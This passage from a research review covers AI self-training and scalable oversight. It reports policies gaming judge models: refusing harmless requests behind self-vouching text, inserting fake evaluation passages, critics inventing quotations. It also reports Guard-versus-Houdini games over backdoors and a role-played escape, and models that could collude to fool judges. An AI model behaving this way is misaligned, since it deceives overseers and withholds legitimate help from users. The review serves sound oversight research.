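Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this second risk in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained models on safety questions with Yuan and colleagues' method and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts on its own answers initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three rounds of training raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. Zhu and colleagues then corrupted some of the labels. After three rounds, quality had barely changed when 80.6% of the labels matched GPT-5's, but had fallen by 13.3 points when 72.1% did.

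Almost all of that loss came from the judge changing. Zhu and colleagues repeated the run with the judge frozen after an identical first update. Between then and the third round, quality fell by 12.8 points with the shared judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. When starting agreement was much lower, at 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 points with the shared judge and 6.0 with the frozen one. Quality still dropped with a frozen judge, from 86.6% to 79.4%, when they filled training with questions on which Qwen2.5-7B judged poorly.

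The safe level of agreement varies with the model and the task, so 80% isn't a general threshold. Training can also fail with ordinary questions and uncorrupted labels. Under those conditions, Llama 3.2 3B's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. It had matched GPT-5's verdicts 71.8% of the time at the start.

### Self-training for the most capable model

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is about as strong as the signal that checks it. Formal proof checkers were the strongest signal, and a model's unaided opinion of itself was the weakest. Even one outside reference can help. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) considered purely self-generated signals unstable, so in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* they had a small model rank its own answers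 against one answer per question from a stronger model. A developer that has the strongest model has no such teacher but can still use answer keys, tests and proof checkers.

Self-training is a reasonable way for a developer with no stronger teacher to make a model reliable at tasks it succeeds at only occasionally. A strong model has more to gain because it tends to judge its own work better. The experiments suggest planning for a few rounds, checking for lost abilities after each, and expecting larger gains where a program can verify the answers.

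Values are harder, because no program can verify them. If a model slightly prefers flattery to honesty, it will grade flattering answers higher and train on them, and its own grades will probably show improvement. In these experiments, all the measurements that exposed failures came from outside the training loop. Zhu and colleagues needed GPT-5 to see that the 3B model's safety answers had deteriorated. Xu and colleagues tested whether self-training weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests, but their results were too noisy to rule out a drop of about eleven points. The developer therefore needs people or an independently trained model to check the policy's preferences, even if its abilities are improving.

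## What happens when the policy is more capable than its labeler?

A policy that is more capable than its judge tends to improve for a while and then learn to win the judge's approval with worse answers. Policies that are less capable than their judges often do the same, so it isn't clear that the policy's greater capability is the cause.

There are two accounts of what determines how much a policy exploits its judge. In the gap account, exploitation gets worse as the policy pulls further ahead of the judge. In the judge account, exploitation depends on the judge's own quality, whichever policy it is grading. If the gap account is right, every more capable policy needs a more capable judge, whereas under the judge account, a judge that is good enough at a task can stay in use as policies improve. The accounts are hard to tell apart because a better judge also narrows the gap.

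### A formula for the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models supervision as a game in which a Guard tries to catch misbehavior and a Houdini tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating for the game, and the Guard's chance of winning is calculated with the same formula that Raychev and colleagues used for stories. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

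Engels and colleagues distinguished a model's rating in one game from its general ability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena ratings. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat for models too weak to play, then rises with general ability, then flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. They fitted lines of this shape to four games between language models: the party game Mafia, a debate whose judge must pick the right side, hiding a backdoor in a program, and a role-played escape from an AI company.

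They used these lines to estimate how often supervision would succeed against a Houdini 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These estimates allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages helps only up to a point. Suppose skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability, and the Houdini leads by 500 points in general ability and by 300 in the game. A single check succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, each check succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, all three checks succeed only 16%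 of the time.

The fitted lines only partly support the gap account. In debate and the escape game, the Houdini's rating hardly changed with general ability, while the Guard's rose. In those games, a more capable Houdini is no harder to supervise and only the Guard's ability matters, as in the judge account. In the backdoor game, the Houdini's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's barely changed. But stronger models won mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and a working backdoor was no harder to spot when a stronger model had written it.

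I would not use these percentages to predict what happens in training, because Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive and no model learned from its losses, whereas a policy in training gets thousands of attempts against the same judge.

### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

Telling the accounts apart requires policy-judge pairs with similar gaps but different judges. Wang built such pairs from two policies, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B and 1.5B, and eight judges of 0.6B to 8B. The policies had first learned from 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school math problems. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution but no answer key, and the reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang did not train the judges for this task or penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point. Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps.

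The 0.5B policy started at 33% accuracy on 200 held-out problems and the 1.5B policy at 61%. The table shows their accuracy after 150 training steps. The last column measures exploitation as the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, divided by the largest increase possible. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, an increase of 31 points out of a possible 84, or 0.37.

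| Policy | Judge | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepted, start to step 150 | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | Not logged | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 78% to 99% | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 44% | 65% to 93% | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 59% | 69% to 90% | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 66% to 78% | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 1B | 2% | 62% to 100% | 0.99 |
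| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% to 100% | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 11% | 60% to 91% | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% to 91% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 21% | 59% to 94% | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 30% | 60% to 88% | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% to 58% | 0.37 |

In every pairing where Wang recorded how many answers the judges accepted, that number rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. No pairing raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage.

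Most of the wrong answers that judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution. Of 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang examined, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. The 0.6B judge also accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were cut off before the end.

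A developer watching only the training problems could have missed all this. With the 7B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy on its training answers rose from 23% to 47%. Those answers were sampled at random, whereas the held-out test used the policy's most likely answer. In the pairings Wang checked, training had mostly made the sampled answers resemble the most likely answer, without making that answer correct more often.

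Wang then ran the same recipe with an answer key in place of the judge. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. The declines can be, since the 0.5B policy was still at 32% after 150 steps with the answer key.

### What the pairings can settle

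Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test the gap account. In one, a 3B judge graded the 0.5B policy and a 7B judge graded the 1.5B policy, making the judges 6.3 and 4.9 times their policies' size. By the gap account, the 0.5B policy should have taken longer to exploit its judge, but exploitation reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and 90 with the 7B judge. The other comparison also went against the gap account. Exploitation reached 0.5 after 19 steps with a judge 3.1 times its policy's size and after 37 steps with a judge 2.0 times its policy's size.

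Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but size didn't reliably predict this across families. Judges of 7B to 8B ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. AUC on the policy's answers before training didn't fully predict the outcome either, since the Llama and OLMo judges had nearly the same AUC, 0.842 and 0.829.

Over all twelve pairings, exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. That looks like a win for the judge account, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The way Wang measured the gap explains much of the difficulty:

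$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy})$$

The logit of a number is its log-odds. For the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy, the logit gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. With only two policies, the gap is always the judge's score minus one of two constants, so the gap and the judge's score rise and fall together. Twelve pairings that share judges and policies, with two to four runs each, can't separate their effects.

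A more basic limit is that the judge was at least as large as the policy in eleven of the twelve pairings, while the gap account is mainly about policies more capable than their judges. In the other pairing, the 1.5B policy was larger than its 0.6B judge but hardly more skilled, solving 61% of the held-out problems to the judge's 58.5%. The 0.6B judge did no worse than the 1.5B judge, but both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the comparison could not reveal a difference. Wang had first tried a 0.5B judge from the policy's own family and dropped it because its AUC of 0.581 was below the minimum set in advance.

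A model can exploit itself in the same way. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school math using their own verdicts, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other families, up to 14B, also accepted some of the wrong answers that had passed, and a strict panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of them. Wang found less transfer between judges. Answers that exploited the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely passed a 3B Llama judge, though answers that exploited the 3B and 7B Qwen judges sometimes did.

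Zhou also derives that the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. The excess can therefore reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 5 points for one that is right 95% of the time. More capable policies are thus less exposed on tasks they mostly solve, which is evidence against the simple view that the problem grows with the policy's capability lead over its labeler.

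In Zhou's experiments, a judge that committed to its own answer before grading the policy's accepted no wrong answers during training. But this defense depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and a judge that can't will presumably reject correct answers. The defense is therefore least useful when the policy is much more capable than the judge.

### A policy that overtakes its judge

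The clearest test of a policy that is more capable than its labeler comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Google hasn't published either model's size. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

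For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Weak supervision therefore took the policy about six points beyond the judge's own ability, but accuracy then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The policy had learned to add text aimed at the judge, including passages written to look like an evaluation of the solution. About 90% of answers contained such passages by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

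Weakening the judge, by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, made the policy start exploiting it sooner. Kenton and colleagues describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. The result fits that description, but it equally fits the explanation that exploitation depends on the judge's own ability rather than its gap with the policy. Because the policy stayed the same, the weakened judge was both worse at judging and further behind the policy.

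The judge's errors may be easy to learn because a way of pleasing the judge on one problem seems to work on the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. With only a fifth of the training problems, a policy trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on old ones, but the gap was much smaller for a policy trained on the judge's verdicts. Yue and Vance found that wrong verdicts on single trivia answers barely carried over to new questions, so how well errors transfer may depend on whether they concern facts or style. In a preliminary run, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it scored them one at a time.

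Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the stronger model knew more than it could convey to the judge. They trained it on true labels to classify another model's solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. Since the model could learn to classify the solutions itself, the slow improvement came from the judge, which either was hard to sway from its first impression or gave votes too noisy to learn from.

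Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further than either account in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title. They hypothesize that a policy trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the training process prevents that. If they are right, the gap and the judge's quality affect only how soon exploitation starts.

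### Giving the weak judge an opponent to listen to

DeepMind's candidate for that extra help is debate, in which a second model argues against the first in front of the judge. The judge should find a mistake easier to spot once the other model has pointed it out. Debate is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, which means using a weaker supervisor to check a stronger system.

An earlier DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), measured how much this helps a judge when no model is being trained. It gave judges questions with two possible answers, drawn from nine datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

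Debate helped most when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Every judge except Gemma 7B then did better than it did alone. When everyone had the same information, the picture was mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone, same information |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
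| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

So the debate didn't help the weakest judge, which couldn't make use of it, or the strongest, which didn't need it. The study also tested a single adviser that picks an answer and argues for it, much as a policy does when it tries to satisfy a judge. Judges found a wrong adviser about as convincing as a right one. When the model that chose its side had to debate an opponent, judges were much better at noticing its wrong choices but somewhat worse at backing its right ones.

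Preventing wrong acceptances is more valuable for training than preventing wrong rejections. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about code and logic tasks, reports that debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and most of the benefit came from the critic's opening message.

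In the 2026 training runs, one model played both roles. It wrote a solution, and then, as critic, wrote a short case against it. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and mostly held there. That peak recovers about 45% of the distance between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

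The gain is only two points, based on three runs without debate and four with it. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate was better at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. I think the steadiness matters more than the peak, since without an answer key nobody would have known when to stop training. Some of that steadiness may come from slower learning, because debate ran at a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

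Debate also required a limit on the critic's length. Without one, the critic won almost every time by writing more, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even then, the critic learned to nitpick and use emphatic language, including when it was told to confirm correct solutions. With the weakened judge, it also invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the weakened judge's disadvantage, bringing accuracy close to that of the standard judge without a reply.

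Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about the critic's behavior, because developers would keep only the solver. That seems right as long as bad arguments don't displace good ones. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver improved but the critic increasingly exploited the judge, so the balance between good and bad arguments is delicate.

### Larger judges fall too

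A policy can exploit its judge without being more capable than it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three policies of 4B to 8B parameters on general user requests, which have no answer key. The judges were Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B, trained on scores from the gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b.

When judges gave a score immediately, every policy eventually exploited its judge, even when the judge was a 14B model, larger than any policy. Most policies reached the judge's maximum score of 9 while the gold evaluator's score fell. Larger judges generally delayed this fall and allowed a higher peak gold score, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reward models.

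4B and 8B judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem. The gold evaluator's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Nothing before training had suggested such a large difference. On a fixed test where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold evaluator, the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, slightly below the 87.8 of the 14B judge that scored without reasoning first.

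Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 of the best-scoring policy's answers. In every one, the policy refused a harmless request and surrounded the refusal with text that vouched for it. This text misled the gold evaluator, and rewriting the evaluator's instructions to warn against this specific pattern didn't help.

The same kind of manipulation also worked on a judge that had played no part in training, GPT-4.1, which ArenaHard uses to rank models. An 8B Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers used this manipulation to score 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4 and 86.8.

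These results are hard to reconcile with the gap account, since an 8B policy fooled two far more capable evaluators. They also fit poorly with the simple form of the judge account, because gpt-oss-120b is a better judge than a 14B model by any ordinary test, yet it was no safer. Evidently, a model can be good at comparing ordinary answers without being hard to manipulate.

The reasoning judges may have picked up the gold evaluator's weaknesses by imitating its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the judges only to match the gold evaluator's scores, the policies exploited the judges in the usual way, and the policies' scores from the gold evaluator fell. A developer who trains a small judge to imitate a large model's reasoning could end up with a policy that exploits both.

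### Why summaries went better

Lee and colleagues got clear gains from a labeler the same size as the policy, and human raters confirmed the gains. Their experiment differed from the later ones in several ways.

| Experiment | Task | Judge trained for it? | Penalty for drifting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries | No | Yes | Better, by human raters |
| Wang | Grade-school math | No | No | Flat or worse |
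| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Competition math | No | Not reported | Better, then worse |
| Liu and colleagues | General requests | Yes | Tried, no benefit | Better, then worse |

One difference is that math has a checkable answer, while the quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste. A convincing wrong solution is still wrong, but a summary that appeals to a judge will often appeal to a person too. This helps explain why a weak judge's approval was more informative on summaries. Raters may also have missed some exploitation because they share some of the judge's tastes, such as a preference for length. Even on matters of taste, a policy can eventually exploit its judge, as in Liu and colleagues' study, where most requests were of this kind.

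Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of the penalty for drifting with their 14B judge, and the policies exploited the judge at every strength. The penalty therefore may not explain why Lee and colleagues' results differed from Wang's, even though Lee and colleagues used one and Wang did not. A strong enough penalty would prevent exploitation by stopping the policy from changing at all, but that would also prevent it from improving.

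Training the judge appears to delay the policy's decline, but neither Liu and colleagues' trained judges nor Raychev and colleagues' prevented it. The untrained 4B judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment produced very limited gains, and Raychev and colleagues' trained judges improved policies much more than untrained ones did.

That leaves the length of training, which I think explains most of the difference. Lee and colleagues used an outside model and their own reading of the answers to help them stop at a good point. Kenton and colleagues' policy would also have looked successful if training had stopped at its peak. Wang's policies had no such peak, probably because the training recipe could improve them so little. Even training with the answer key added only about five points for the larger policy, so training with a judge could not produce much improvement before exploitation began.

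It is hard to know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to tell when accuracy had peaked. Liu and colleagues' experiment relied on a 120B evaluator to identify the peak, and the evaluator got it wrong.

### What nobody has tested

No experiment has yet used several judges of different quality to train several policies that are clearly more capable than those judges, so we don't know which of the two accounts is right in the case that matters most. Wang used one smaller judge, which came from another model family and was about as skilled as the policy. Kenton and colleagues used only one policy. Burns and colleagues studied much larger gaps between models but did not use the resulting reward models to train a policy.

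The policies are also small by today's standards. Wang's largest had 1.5B parameters and Liu and colleagues' had 8B, and a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model is far behind the frontier. More capable policies might behave in qualitatively different ways. Wang cites earlier work by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes after a sudden shift in behavior. Testing two sizes of small policy can't show whether language models have a capability threshold at which such a shift occurs.

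Debate is meant for tasks that nobody can check, but it hasn't been tested on them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth, but Liu and colleagues' experience with gpt-oss-120b shows how that can fail. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so they plan to start debate training before a model becomes misaligned.

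This evidence applies only by analogy to models more capable than their human evaluators. Kenton and colleagues used a judge and policy with similar architectures and training data, and they warn that the gap between a person and a superhuman system may produce different failures. A person might notice a crude trick that fools a language model, such as self-praise in a refusal, but miss a subtle error that no one has the expertise to see. The analogy is closer if developers keep using each generation of models to judge the next, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect, with people writing the rules and auditing the results.
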